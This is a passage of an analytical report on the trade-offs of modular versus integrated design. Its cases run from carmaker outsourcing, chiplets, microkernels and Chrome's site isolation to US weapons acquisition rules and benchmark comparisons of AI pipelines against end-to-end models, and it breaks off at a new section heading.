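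Hyundai had more success with less ambitious plans. It gave three established modules, the chassis, instrument panel and front end, to Mobis, a parts company with which it shared owners and managers. Mobis started by assembling parts and gradually took on design, increasing its research staff from 150 engineers in 1999 to 700 in 2007. Between 30% and 40% of them came from Hyundai, and engineers from the two companies met frequently to solve noise and vibration problems. Over time the modules became more integral inside and the companies worked together more closely, the opposite of what the computer analogy implied.

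These two cases are less conclusive than they look. Hyundai grew quickly for many reasons, and profits from spare parts paid for some of Mobis's research. Ford gave up after about two years, which was hardly long enough to learn what a longer programme could achieve. MacDuffie also chose the two companies because they differed. The interviews do establish the mechanism well. Ford expected the module boundaries to make coordination unnecessary, but the boundaries cut through systems whose parts had to work together.

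MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?* gives similar evidence from another carmaker, which it calls Alpha. By the mid-1990s, Alpha had begun to outsource the design of complete systems such as dashboards and seats. Its own engineering teams became smaller and less up to date, and it then had trouble fitting systems together and deciding on trade-offs between them. The article separates physical integration, such as whether a dashboard fits its space, from performance integration, such as how the whole car behaves in a crash. Modular design helps with physical integration but is not enough for performance integration. Zirpoli and Becker's *The limits of design and engineering outsourcing* (2011) refers in its subtitle to "the unfulfilled promises of modularity".

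Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae (2015) conclude that, across the car industry, combining modularity with outsourcing did not deliver the benefits carmakers expected and risked giving suppliers strategic control. Carmakers kept the practices that worked, such as having suppliers deliver finished seats and front ends, but they retained the central role in designing the car and making its systems work together.

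### When customers demand more from standard parts

Personal computers were the model Ford wanted to copy, yet many firms that build computers from standard parts do not rely entirely on those parts. Leo (2022), in *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, studied 177 business units of 173 US firms that assemble complete computer systems compatible with Intel's x86 standard. All of them could buy every component they needed ready-made, but 51% developed or modified at least one hardware or software component.

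Leo and two industry experts also rated how much performance and reliability each firm's customers demanded, from 1 to 10. The analysis controlled for the number of employees, sales of components to other firms and military certification. One extra point of performance demand multiplied the odds of developing or modifying a component by about 1.4, and one extra point of reliability demand by about 1.9. For a firm with a 50% chance of doing so, an extra point of performance demand raises the chance to about 59%, and an extra point of reliability demand raises it to about 65%.

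Leo's explanation is that such firms fine-tune their systems. A firm building a server for a busy website can adjust the network and database settings to suit each other without changing any interface. The product stays modular, but the firm needs people who know how its parts interact. Reliability may matter more than performance, because processors kept getting faster without any effort by the system builder, while unexpected faults between components appear only when someone tests a particular combination. Similarly, an AI developer that sells a pipeline to hospitals could keep every intermediate output readable and still need one team to tune all the stages together.

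The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The same three people judged both what a firm did and what its customers wanted, largely from its catalogues and marketing, so a firm that advertises custom engineering may appear to have demanding customers even if it doesn't. Leo also acknowledges other explanations. For example, some customers want replacement parts for longer than ordinary suppliers offer them, which would give a firm reason to make its own parts even if no tuning were necessary. The study measures what firms chose to do, not whether those choices made their computers work better.

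### Integration and flight delays

Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman had better data on results in their 2010 study of large US airlines, *Does Vertical Integration Affect Firm Performance?* These airlines use regional airlines to operate some of their flights. They own some of the regional airlines and hire others as independent contractors. Forbes and Lederman used records of delays and cancellations to compare large airlines at the same airport on the same day, so that weather and crowding were the same for both.

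Airlines that owned their regional partners performed better on the flights they operated themselves, and their advantage was greater in bad weather and at congested airports. This fits the railway estimates, probably for the same reason. When a storm closes a runway, an airline that owns its partner can hold a small regional plane so that a full jet can leave, while a contractor might resist.

This study is about ownership and flight schedules rather than product design. The comparison may also understate the benefit of ownership, because airlines have the most reason to own their partners where they expect delays to be a problem.

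### Why the survey and the histories disagree

In *The Effects of Product Modularity on Competitive Performance*, Jacobs, Vickery and Droge (2007) surveyed automotive companies and used regressions to relate product modularity to cost, quality, flexibility and cycle time. Greater modularity was associated with better results on all four. But a few years earlier, Ford's engineers had concluded that most modules cost more and that several did not work.

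Some of the disagreement may come from the survey's reliance on respondents' answers, since managers who are pleased with a product may rate both its design and its results highly. Fixson and Park point out that several surveys of this kind infer modularity from its supposed consequences, for instance by asking managers how easily customers can customise the product. A survey that counts flexibility as a sign of modularity will find that modular products are flexible.

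Research on whether modular products lead to modular organisations also uses differing definitions, which Liu (2015), in *Products and Organizations, Mirrors in a Funhouse*, found fall into four groups. Liu cites an earlier review of 102 studies, in which 69% gave at least partial support for the claim that they do and 31% gave none or contradicted it. Liu suspects that researchers are often arguing about different things.

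The price of modularity is measured against the best integral product, but a survey compares a modular product with whatever less modular products other firms make, some of which may be badly designed. A modular product can also be cheaper for reasons unrelated to its design. Starting wages at Mobis's plant in Alabama were \$10.50 an hour, compared with \$15.60 at the nearby Hyundai plant. If labour makes up a fifth of a module's cost, that wage difference lowers the cost by about 7% even if the design is the same, and a manager could honestly report the saving as a benefit of modules.

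The largest difference probably comes from firms' own choices. Suppose modular design would bring a gain of 5 to each of ten products, but also a loss of 2 in six of them and a loss of 10 in the other four. Sensible managers will make only the first six modular, and a survey will find that modular products do better by 3. If a law required all ten to be modular, the average result would be a loss of 0.2. The survey would be right about the products it covered but would poorly predict the effect of compulsory separation.

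Jacobs and colleagues' results also resemble the Hyundai case more than they first appear to. Firms' efforts to integrate their activities accounted for part of the association between modularity and both lower cost and flexibility. This is consistent with modular products doing well when firms continue to coordinate closely, though a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first.

The case histories also have a selection problem, but in the opposite direction. Fixson and Park chose bicycle drivetrains because they were an anomaly, and note that most empirical research finds products such as computers, internet browsers and textbooks becoming more modular over time. The many firms that changed a standard part and carried on as before rarely become case studies. Shimano's case therefore shows that an integral design can take over a modular industry within a few years, but not that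 this is common. Similarly, one failed programme at Ford is little evidence of how often modular designs fail.

### When firms reversed course

Shimano had tried to sell incompatible parts before. In the early 1980s it launched aerodynamic parts that did not work with other firms' components. Most customers saw no value in them, and Shimano expected dealers to buy the special tools. It soon went back to interchangeable parts. The click system was just as incompatible, but riders could feel the benefit on every ride and Shimano gave dealers the tools for free. Shimano's strategy thus failed and then succeeded within about five years, depending on whether buyers wanted the extra performance. The threshold theory of Christensen and his colleagues would predict this.

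The shift to integrated parts was fast when buyers wanted it. Shimano's three main rivals had given up compatible parts within about two and a half years of its first click-shifting system. The share of road bike models with all six parts from one supplier was 13% in 1985, 39% in 1988 and 94% in 1990. A small firm that waited for proof that the change was permanent would have had little time to respond.

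Some moves towards integration were temporary. According to research cited by Fixson and Park, the microprocessor made numerical controllers, the computers that guide machine tools, more integral for only a few years. Once engineers understood the new technology, they went back to dividing the product into modules. Customers can also push an industry towards modularity when they come to care more about price. Sun Microsystems, for example, lost its workstation market to cheaper computers built from standard parts.

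Carmakers have shifted work to and from suppliers several times, usually slowly. According to the Center for Automotive Research's *The Future of Modular Automotive Systems* (2017), US carmakers between 1910 and 1925 bought many of their most important components, especially bodies, from large independent suppliers because they lacked the scale and capital to make them. Ford and General Motors later took over this work themselves. MacDuffie dates the peak of vertical integration in the US industry to the mid-1950s, and carmakers have been handing work back to suppliers ever since. Building or selling factories takes decades, whereas Ford could abandon its 19 modules within about two years because few had gone into production.

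Ford also still had the people it needed to return to its old method. Its purchasing staff and engineers had continued to work component by component, which annoyed Visteon and made modules harder to adopt, but let the vehicle team switch back in the middle of a project. Alpha had let its own teams shrink. Becker and Zirpoli, in *Beyond product architecture*, describe this as a trade-off between using suppliers' innovations and building a firm's own ability to develop products. Engineers learn partly by doing the work, so a firm that stops doing it cannot recover the ability just by cancelling a contract.

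## Measured overheads in computing and defence systems

Software and chip engineers can sometimes build the same system with and without modules and compare the two, which Ford could not do with a car. Sometimes they can only calculate how the other version would have compared. In several cases they also recorded whether their company or customer then decided to accept the overhead of modularity.

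### A separate process for every website

A web page can contain frames, which are smaller windows that show pages from other sites, such as an advertisement or a payment form. Until 2018, Google's Chrome often ran a page and its frames in a single process, a running program with its own area of memory. Chrome relied on checks in its own code to stop the advertisement from reading the payment form.

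Attackers who found a bug could get around those checks. In January 2018, researchers published Spectre, an attack that needs no bug in the browser. A processor saves time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces of the data it read stay in its cache, a small fast memory. Code on a malicious page can make the processor read secret data this way, then work out that data by timing its own memory reads.

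*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes Google's defence against Spectre in Chrome. The browser now gives each site its own process and relies on the operating system to stop processes from reading one another's memory. A page with frames from four other sites needs five processes instead of one. Google had begun the project years before Spectre, to contain ordinary bugs. It took five years and changed or added about 450,000 lines of code, partly because many features assumed that a whole page ran in one process. To find a word on a page, for example, Chrome used to search each frame in turn. It now has to collect matches from several processes without letting one site learn what another site's frame contains.

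In October 2018, Google compared equal groups of Windows users with and without site isolation:

| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Processes for web pages, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total memory, heaviest 1% of use | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until a page shows content, fastest quarter | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same, when going back or forward | 177 ms | 227 ms |

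Overall memory use rose by 9–13%, far less than the number of processes did, because each process had less to do. Page loads slowed by at most 2.25%. Chrome hides most of the delay by starting the new process while it waits for the network and by keeping a spare process ready. Without the spare, the fastest quarter of page loads would have slowed by about 5%. Going back to an earlier page slows the most because Chrome often has the page stored already, so there is no network wait during which to start the process.

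The result also depended heavily on what Google tested. When the team loaded one gaming site by itself, memory use rose by 89% because the page needed ten processes. Real users keep several tabs open, and Chrome lets frames from the same site share a process across tabs. Testing only the gaming site would have overstated the typical memory increase about sevenfold.

Google accepted the extra memory use because the alternatives were worse. Browser makers had reduced the precision of the clocks that web pages can read, but attackers could build their own timers, and some legitimate applications stopped working. Browser makers had also added safeguards to the code that web pages run, but these slowed some workloads by up to 15% and did not stop every variant of the attack. After adding site isolation, Chrome restored the precise clocks and removed the safeguards, which recovered some of the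 lost speed.

The security gain is harder to measure. Reis and colleagues counted 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let one site read another's documents, the kind that site isolation blocks by design. Reports of such bugs fell from nine in the six months before site isolation launched to two in the six months after. The numbers are small, and bug hunters may have turned to other targets. Site isolation also does not protect images from other sites or stop attacks that cross between processes.

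According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome isolates every site on desktop computers but only sites that users log into on Android phones, which usually have less memory. Firefox began rolling out the same separation in May 2021 (The Hacker News, 2021), so Chrome had used the extra memory for nearly three years before Firefox began to. Few users choose a browser because it uses a tenth less memory, so $g$ was probably small in the two-firm game, and Spectre gave both firms the same reason to accept the extra memory use.

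### Processors built from several dies

AMD's modular design cost less to make than an integral one would have. In 2017, the company launched EPYC, a server processor with 32 cores (the units that run programs) spread over four dies, or separate pieces of silicon. *Pioneering Chiplet Technology and Design* (Naffziger, Beck and colleagues, 2021), as quoted by The Next Platform, compares this design with a single die containing all 32 cores. The single die would have measured 777 mm². The four dies measured 213 mm² each, or 852 mm² together, about 10% more. AMD nevertheless estimated that the four-die processor cost only 0.59 times as much to make.

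The saving comes from defects. A speck of dust can ruin a die, and on a large die it ruins more silicon. If defects fall at random with an average of $D$ per square centimetre, the share of good dies of area $A$ is $e^{-AD}$. AMD used its own defect data, but in this simple model a $D$ of 0.11 reproduces its estimate:

| Design | Good dies | Silicon used per working processor |
|---|---|---|
| One large die | 43% | 18.3 cm² |
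| Four small dies, tested before assembly | 79% | 10.8 cm² |
| Four small dies, tested only after assembly | 39% of processors work | 21.8 cm² |

The last row shows how much the saving depends on verifiability. If AMD could test only the finished processor, one bad die would spoil three good ones, and the modular design would use 19% more silicon than the single die. The saving also depends on the factory's defect rate. In the same model, the single die becomes cheaper below about 0.016 defects per square centimetre.

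Performance suffered somewhat because signals between dies travel further than signals within one, which adds delay and uses power. The links occupy only 2 mm² each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2017* (2017), but the dies also carry duplicate controllers that a single die would not need. In a later white paper, AMD (2024) acknowledges that problems in packaging and connecting the dies can reduce the share of working processors even when each die is more likely to be free of defects. The 0.59 figure is AMD's own estimate comparing a real product with a hypothetical one.

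AMD could also use the same die in other products, which spread the design cost. For the second generation, it put the cores on dies made with a new, expensive process and moved the input and output circuits to a separate die made with an older, cheaper one. That version reached 64 cores, more than AMD considered possible on one die. Chipmaking equipment can print a die only up to a certain size, so beyond that size there is no integral design to compare with. The voice assistant is the opposite case, because its modular design could never recover a speaker's tone from a transcript.

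AMD designed the dies and the links between them. Its customers got a cheaper processor but could not replace a die with one from another company.

### Framework's soldered memory

Framework sells computers that their owners can repair and upgrade, so its customers pay partly for replaceability. Yet the small desktop it launched in 2025 has its memory soldered to the main circuit board. Owners cannot add more later, and if a memory chip fails they have to replace the board.

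Framework chose this design for bandwidth, the amount of data that the memory can deliver each second. The desktop's AMD processor has a 256-bit memory connection that carries 32 bytes at a time, 8 billion times a second, or 256 GB/s. A typical computer with two plug-in DDR5 modules has a 128-bit connection that makes 5.6 billion transfers a second, or about 90 GB/s. Sockets and longer wires distort electrical signals, and the problem grows with speed. Framework said that it spent months with AMD looking for a way to use replaceable modules and concluded that they could not work at the wide connection's full speed.

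The difference matters to buyers who want to run language models at home, one of the uses Framework advertised. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a standard model must read nearly all its parameters from memory. If those take up 40 GB, the soldered memory allows at most 6.4 tokens per second and the plug-in modules about 2.2. Adding more memory in the sockets would not close that gap.

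Framework gave up replaceability only where keeping it would have reduced performance this much. It kept a standard-sized main board, a standard type of power supply and replaceable storage. The company had more reason than most to keep the socket, so its decision to drop it is good evidence that the performance loss would have been large.

### How microkernels became faster

Sometimes a modular design is slow because its first builders implemented it badly. The best-known example is the microkernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the computer. In a conventional design such as Linux, it includes the file system, network software and device drivers, and a fault in any of them can crash the machine. A microkernel keeps only a few basic functions and moves the rest into separate processes that exchange messages, which takes extra time.

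Mach, which Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1980s, needed about 115 microseconds to deliver a short message on a 50 MHz Intel 486 processor. The German computer scientist Jochen Liedtke reported in *Improving IPC by Kernel Design* (1993) that his L3 system needed about 5 microseconds on the same kind of processor, and he used the same approach in its successor, L4. If a program made 2,000 requests a second to the file system, each requiring a message there and a message back, the messages alone would take up 46% of the processor's time on Mach and 2% on L3.

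Liedtke got this speed by designing the whole kernel around messages. The kernel passed short messages in the processor's registers rather than through memory, and copied long ones once instead of twice. It usually switched straight to the receiving process without running the scheduler to choose the next process, and its code was small enough to leave most of the cache free for other programs.

Faster messages do not guarantee a faster system, so Härtig, Hohmuth, Liedtke and colleagues tested complete ones in *The Performance of µ-Kernel-Based Systems* (1997). They ran Linux as a process on top of L4 and compared it with ordinary Linux and with a version that ran on Mach:

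| Task | Ordinary Linux | Linux on L4 | Linux on Mach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest request to the operating system | 1.7 µs | 4.0 µs | 111 µs |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 476 s | 506 s | 605 s |

The simplest request to the operating system took more than twice as long with Linux running on L4 as on ordinary Linux, but a compilation took only 6% longer because programs spend most of their time on other work. On Mach, the compilation took 27% longer. Developers had already tried to speed up the Mach version by moving Linux back inside the kernel, which reduced the slowdown to 17% but gave up the protection of keeping them separate. Liedtke's redesign, L4, had a smaller slowdown and kept Linux outside the kernel.

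Linux on L4 was still one large process, so the experiment measured the overhead of only one boundary. A system that also separated the file system, the network software and every driver would send more messages. Still, anyone who had judged microkernels by Mach would have greatly overestimated their unavoidable overhead, and people could make the same mistake with the first version of any modular design.

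A small kernel is also easier to check. In 2009, a team in Australia finished a computer-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a kernel in the same family, meets its specification. The code was only about 8,700 lines long.

### When checking parts separately pays

Checking a part by itself also takes work, and is worthwhile only under some conditions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured when it is worthwhile in *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*. They used a tool that turns a program into one large logical formula and searches for an input that would make the program fail. The tool writes out each loop step by step, up to a fixed number of repetitions. If a program uses the same function (a named piece of code) ten times, the tool writes out that function's loops ten times.

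A function contract avoids this repetition. It states what must be true before the function runs, what the function guarantees afterwards and which data it may change. The tool checks the function against its contract once, then relies on the contract instead of rechecking the function's code wherever the program uses it.

Let $T_E$ be the time it takes to check the function against its contract, $T_D$ the time to check one use directly with all the code included, and $T_R$ the time to check one use with the contract in place of the code. For $K$ uses, direct checking takes $K T_D$ and separate checking takes $T_E + K T_R$. Separate checking is therefore faster when $K$ is greater than

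$$K^* = \frac{T_E}{T_D - T_R}.$$

One of the test functions forces each number in a list into a permitted range and adds up the results. For a list of ten numbers, $T_E$ was 1,787 milliseconds, $T_D$ was 597 and $T_R$ was 5, so $K^* = 1{,}787/592 = 3.02$. By this formula, the contract should save time from the fourth use. It already did so at the third, when separate checking took 1.8 seconds and direct checking took 2.7. The time for direct checking grows faster than the formula assumes, because the tool has to analyse all the copies together. With ten uses, direct checking took 42 seconds, while separate checking still took 1.8. With only one use, separate checking took three times as long as direct checking.

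The break-even number of uses, $K^*$, varied widely between programs. In one benchmark it was 0.05, so the first use of the contract saved many times more time than the initial check took. Checking the function alone took 124 milliseconds, compared with 2,639 milliseconds inside the rest of the program. In another benchmark $K^*$ was 9.56. For a program that reads security certificates and has no loops, using a contract saved almost no time per use, so no number of uses would make up for the time spent on the initial check.

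Separate checking can also finish when direct checking runs out of time. Wang and colleagues tried it on ML-KEM, a standard encryption method, at its real size. Direct checking timed out after ten minutes with one tool and took 599.7 seconds with another. With contracts, the two tools took 105 and 240 seconds.

These times exclude the time people spend writing the contracts, and a poorly written contract is of limited use. Of the 197 contracts in the ML-KEM code, 68 guarantee nothing about the function's result. The tool can use such a contract to check that the function does not corrupt memory, but the contract gives no information about what the function computed. A contract whose guarantee is too weak can also cause a false alarm. In ordinary C code, an engineer can fix this by stating the guarantee more precisely, but a precise guarantee is much harder to write for a speech recogniser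 or another stage of an AI pipeline.

### Modular weapons by law

The US military faces a similar calculation with its weapons. An open interface has a one-time cost and may save money at every later upgrade. The initial cost and any savings can be decades apart, and Congress has limited programme managers' discretion over the decision.

Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires major weapons programmes that passed certain approval stages after 1 January 2019 to use a "modular open system approach" wherever practicable. Congress extended the rule to other defence programmes in 2021. The military must be able to add, remove or replace major components over the system's life. The rule also requires verification that the relevant interfaces follow widely supported standards, if suitable ones exist, or that the contractor has delivered machine-readable descriptions of them. The aim is to let the military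 buy upgrades and replacements from competing suppliers. A law for fiscal 2026 tightened the definition to require non-proprietary interfaces, but Field (2025), in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*, notes that the law still does not require the approach across programmes.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 programmes for *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025). By their own account, 14 used a modular open approach to at least some extent, though for some of them it covered little more than connections to other systems. Most of the 14 had not addressed all the required planning elements in their documents. Only four programmes told bidders which major components, at a minimum, had to be separable. None of the 20 had formally compared the costs and benefits of modularity, not even those that decided against it because it seemed too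 expensive.

The Air Force at first planned an open design for the B-52 bomber's radar that could accept new technology until 2050 and beyond. To save money, it then had to use an existing radar, whose design belonged to the manufacturer. Officials estimated that opening up the design would cost \$40m to \$60m, which they decided they could not afford on a reduced budget, and they worried about delay. Test failures and other problems still delayed the programme by ten months.

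Without an analysis that estimates the savings, nobody can tell whether they were right. Suppose the open design would have cost \$50m and saved \$20m at each upgrade, with an upgrade every eight years. The savings would cover the cost by the third upgrade, after 24 years. If the Air Force discounts future savings at 3% a year, because money spent now could have gone to other uses, it would take five upgrades and 40 years. With savings of \$40m per upgrade, two upgrades would be enough even after discounting.

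Managers also have little reason to make one. GAO found that they focus on the cost and schedule of acquiring a weapon, although acquisition may account for only 30% of its lifetime cost. Most of the savings from an open interface come after acquisition, often in a later budget, and some go to other programmes. The Space Force rejected the approach for two weather satellites because upgrading them after launch would cost too much. Officials at the Pentagon's research and engineering office replied that other satellites could have reused the parts, but the weather programme would have had to pay for that benefit.

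Senior leaders can change whether a programme adopts an open design, as two closely related missiles show. The Navy's extended-range anti-radar missile went ahead without one. Its officials said they lacked the money and could not recall whether anyone had analysed the business case. The Air Force's Stand-in Attack Weapon is a modified version of the same missile, and its managers at first wanted only to repackage the Navy's systems. The Air Force's acquisition leaders refused, required an open standard and provided funding for it. They expect this to make development slower and more expensive but later changes much cheaper. The first upgrades of the two missiles will provide a rare chance to test that expectation.

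The Air Force now requires this standard for all new programmes in its weapons directorate, and officials say some companies have begun including it in Navy bids without being asked. A large customer can evidently make suppliers compete within a modular design.

Refusing a modular design can also be reasonable. A missile flies only once, so cheaper repairs are worth less than they would be on an aircraft, although faster upgrades may still be valuable. The phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" allows for such cases, but it also lets a programme treat a tight budget as proof that modularity is impracticable.

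GAO recommended that the Pentagon develop a method for comparing the costs and benefits of modular design, and the Pentagon agreed. In a February 2025 guidebook, it told programmes to do the analysis but gave no specific method. In June 2026, a Pentagon representative told GAO that the department was not pursuing ways to estimate the costs and was concentrating instead on making modular design a core part of its requests to contractors. This may produce more modular weapons, but the department still won't know which are worth the extra money.

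## Experiments comparing AI pipelines with end-to-end models

AI researchers can often build both a pipeline and an end-to-end model and test them on the same task. A fair test would give both the same underlying model, training data and computing. Few published tests match all three, so the scores have to be interpreted in light of any differences.

### Language models with assigned roles

A common kind of AI pipeline passes a problem through several language model calls, each with its own role. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested one with three roles. A planner proposes an answer, an executor works on the problem after seeing that answer, and a critic reviews the result. In the simple version, each role only passes on its answer. In the traceable version, the roles use a fixed format and the system stores every answer,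 so anyone who knows the correct answer can see where a mistake began.

The questions were multiple choice and came from AGIEval (standardised exams), PythonIO (programming) and LogiQA (logic). Barrak used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model, which the paper calls 3.5 in one place and 4 elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the same model filled all three roles:

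| Test | Model | Alone | Simple pipeline | Traceable pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | GPT-4o | 43.7 | 57.4 | 77.2 |
| AGIEval | Claude Sonnet | 58.2 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| AGIEval | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| PythonIO | GPT-4o | 69.3 | 73.2 | 89.0 |
| PythonIO | Claude Sonnet | 53.5 | 61.4 | 97.6 |
| PythonIO | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| LogiQA | GPT-4o | 67.5 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
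| LogiQA | Claude Sonnet | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| LogiQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5 | 81.3 | 85.2 |

The traceable pipeline greatly improved the two weaker models' results on exams and programming, but barely improved them on logic. Barrak concludes that pipelines without structured handoffs do worse than a competent single model, but this conclusion compares GPT-4o pipelines with Gemini alone. Even the simple pipeline did better than GPT-4o alone on all three tests.

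The pipeline made three calls and GPT-4o alone made one, so the pipeline used more computing. GPT-4o alone answered in about 0.7 seconds, which leaves little time to work through a hard question. Some of the pipeline's improvement probably came from the extra computing and not from dividing the work into roles. A single GPT-4o with three attempts would have been a better baseline.

Barrak reports that traceable pipelines cost about two to three times as much as single models, roughly what one would expect from three calls. The reported eight- to tenfold rise in median delay is harder to interpret because it compares about 2 seconds in light settings with 20–25 seconds in heavy ones, and so includes the difference between fast and slow models. On AGIEval, Gemini alone took 16 times as long as GPT-4o alone. Three consecutive calls to one model should take about three times as long as one call,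 plus some time for the longer prompts.

The stored answers did show which role to change. As planner on AGIEval, GPT-4o introduced an error in 40% of cases and Gemini in 7%. A developer could therefore use Gemini to plan, Claude to execute and GPT-4o to review. That combination scored 92.4% on AGIEval and 99.2% on PythonIO, matching Gemini alone on both, and scored slightly lower than Gemini on LogiQA. The mixed pipeline therefore gave the developer a record of each step but no extra accuracy. In ordinary use, when nobody knows the right answers, the developer also needs a way to check that record for mistakes.

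### What it costs to check a clinical note

*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) measured how such checks affect performance. The system it tested turns a doctor-patient conversation into a clinical note with four sections. One model writes the note. Separate evaluators, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, check whether the conversation supports each claim, whether important facts are missing and whether each fact is in the right section. If the note fails, the first model revises it. The system rejects any note that still fails after three rounds.

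The researchers kept the evaluators fixed and changed the writer. They compared GPT-4.1 with a version of Google's Gemma 3 small enough to run on one consumer computer. The training was unequal, since only the small model had practised on 9,250 examples from the same collection. They also tried a combination in which the small model wrote every note first and GPT-4.1 rewrote the ones that the evaluators rejected. For 250 synthetic conversations, the results were:

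| | GPT-4.1 writes every note | Small model writes first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing | \$2.50 | \$0.73 |
| Cost of verification | \$26.78 | \$50.31 |
| Total cost per note | \$0.117 | \$0.204 |
| Notes accepted | 98.4% | 99.6% |

Verification accounted for 91% of the cost when GPT-4.1 wrote every note and 99% in the combined system. Each round needed at least 13 evaluator calls on average, and many of them included the whole conversation. The cheaper writer made the system 1.74 times as expensive because its notes needed more rounds of checking. These figures exclude the cost of running the small model's computer.

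This spending pays for reading and checking the text. It is not strictly a cost of modularity, because a note from an end-to-end model would need the same checks. A company that keeps all intermediate steps readable but pays no one to read those steps gets none of the benefit of readability.

With up to three rounds of revision, the share of notes the evaluators accepted rose from 74.8% to 98.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 26.8% to 75.2% for the small model. But the evaluators both request the changes and judge the result, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. Of the 183 notes that the small model revised, 176 received a higher completeness score from the evaluators, while 165 moved further from the wording of the collection's reference note. Only 32.4% of the reference notes would pass, mostly because the completeness standard is so strict. Acceptance therefore means that a note satisfies a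 demanding checklist, and no clinician judged whether the accepted notes were better.

Fatehi and colleagues also found that written instructions did not reliably control the small model. When it added a missing fact to one section, it sometimes damaged another, such as by copying the treatment plan into the assessment. Telling it to leave the good sections alone did not work well enough. The researchers then wrote software that replaces only the sections with outstanding complaints and leaves the rest unchanged. Enforcing this rule in software takes almost no computation and works whether or not the model follows instructions. The score for putting facts in the right section still fell slightly over five rounds, from 0.803 to 0.777.

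### Translating speech with and without a transcript

Speech translation allows a cleaner comparison because both designs take the same recording and produce the same kind of text. A cascade transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript, like the first two stages of the voice assistant. A direct model produces the translation from the audio.

Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Hearing to Translate*, comparing 22 systems on 16 speech datasets covering 13 language pairs, with no model over 32 billion parameters. They concluded that cascades were the most reliable overall, although the best direct models matched or beat them in several settings.

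Most of those comparisons involved different language models. To separate the effect of the design from that of the model, Papi and colleagues compared the direct model Qwen3-Omni with cascades that used Qwen3, the same language model in its text-only form. Their score estimates translation quality out of 100. When two systems differ by two points, people agree with the ranking about 90% of the time.

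| Speech collection and direction | Qwen3-Omni | Whisper + Qwen3 | Best cascade with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| CoVoST2, from English | 87.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| CoVoST2, into English | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| EuroParl-ST, from English | 91.8 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| EuroParl-ST, into English | 87.4 | 86.2 | 87.9 |
| WMT, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

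The direct model beat a cascade using the popular recogniser Whisper every time, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. It beat a cascade using the best of the four recognisers in five rows and lost in two, always by less than two points. Choosing the best recogniser after seeing the scores slightly overstates the cascade's performance. But a developer can try several recognisers on its own recordings and keep the best one, which is the option that Baldwin and Clark valued. Three of the four recognisers came first in at least one row.

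The two kinds of system still did not have equal resources. Qwen3-Omni needed additional training to connect speech with the language model, while the cascades combined existing parts. The cascade may therefore be cheaper to build even when the gap in quality is small.

A small human evaluation also found little difference. Native speakers gave a leading cascade an average of 81.7 out of 100 and the direct model Voxtral 80.4. Voxtral left out material ten times and the cascade six times, too few errors to support a firm conclusion.

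The designs differed more on difficult recordings. Most direct models handled background noise at least as well as the cascades. The cascades' speech recognisers often invented words, and the translation model, which had no access to the audio, repeated or amplified the mistakes. The cascades had the advantage on very long recordings. Two direct models lost more than 90% of their quality when translating whole talks, while several cascades lost almost none.

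Cascades also did better than most direct models on emotional speech. A transcript leaves out tone, but a written translation depends mainly on the words, so what Billa called the acoustic surplus is small.

The number of stages was a poor guide to speed. The two slowest systems were Qwen3-Omni, a direct model, and a cascade that used the language model Aya. Both took about 27–34 times as long as the speech models that used no separate language model. Voxtral, also a direct model, was up to 33 times faster than those two. These times are for complete recordings, so they do not measure how long a listener would wait for the first words of a live translation.

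### When the training data are equal

Pareras, Gállego and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs*, came closer to a controlled experiment. They trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter language model to transcribe speech and then translate it, and another version of the same model to translate it directly. The comparison isolates the effect of requiring readable text before the answer, although the first version isn't a true cascade because a single model produces both the transcript and the translation.

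With the same initial training data, transcribing speech before translating it clearly outperformed translating it directly, by an average of about 5 points on BLEU, a score based on matching words and phrases in a reference translation. The pipeline could learn from large collections of transcribed speech and translated text, while speech paired directly with translations is scarcer.

The researchers then made more direct examples by having a language model translate existing transcripts, and trained separate models on 20%, 40% and so on up to all of them. The transcribing version performed best with 20% of these examples and got worse as more were added. Its transcripts also deteriorated, with up to 7% more word errors in one variant and 13% more in another. The direct version kept improving and used roughly half as much computing, but did not overtake the best transcribing version. At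 these data sizes, the readable step therefore improved accuracy but required more computing. The direct version might become more accurate with more examples than the experiment used.

Direct models sometimes beat cascades even when data are scarce. In tests on Nigerian languages, *NaijaS2ST* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 and a direct model with extra training both beat a pipeline of separate models. *Ti-Audio* (2026) reports that its own direct model did similarly well on Tibetan. Errors inherited from the recogniser plausibly explain both results. However, neither result isolates the effect of architecture. Gemini 3.1 is a different language model from the translators in the Nigerian pipeline, and the Tibetan test comes from the model's own developers.

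### When the output is speech too

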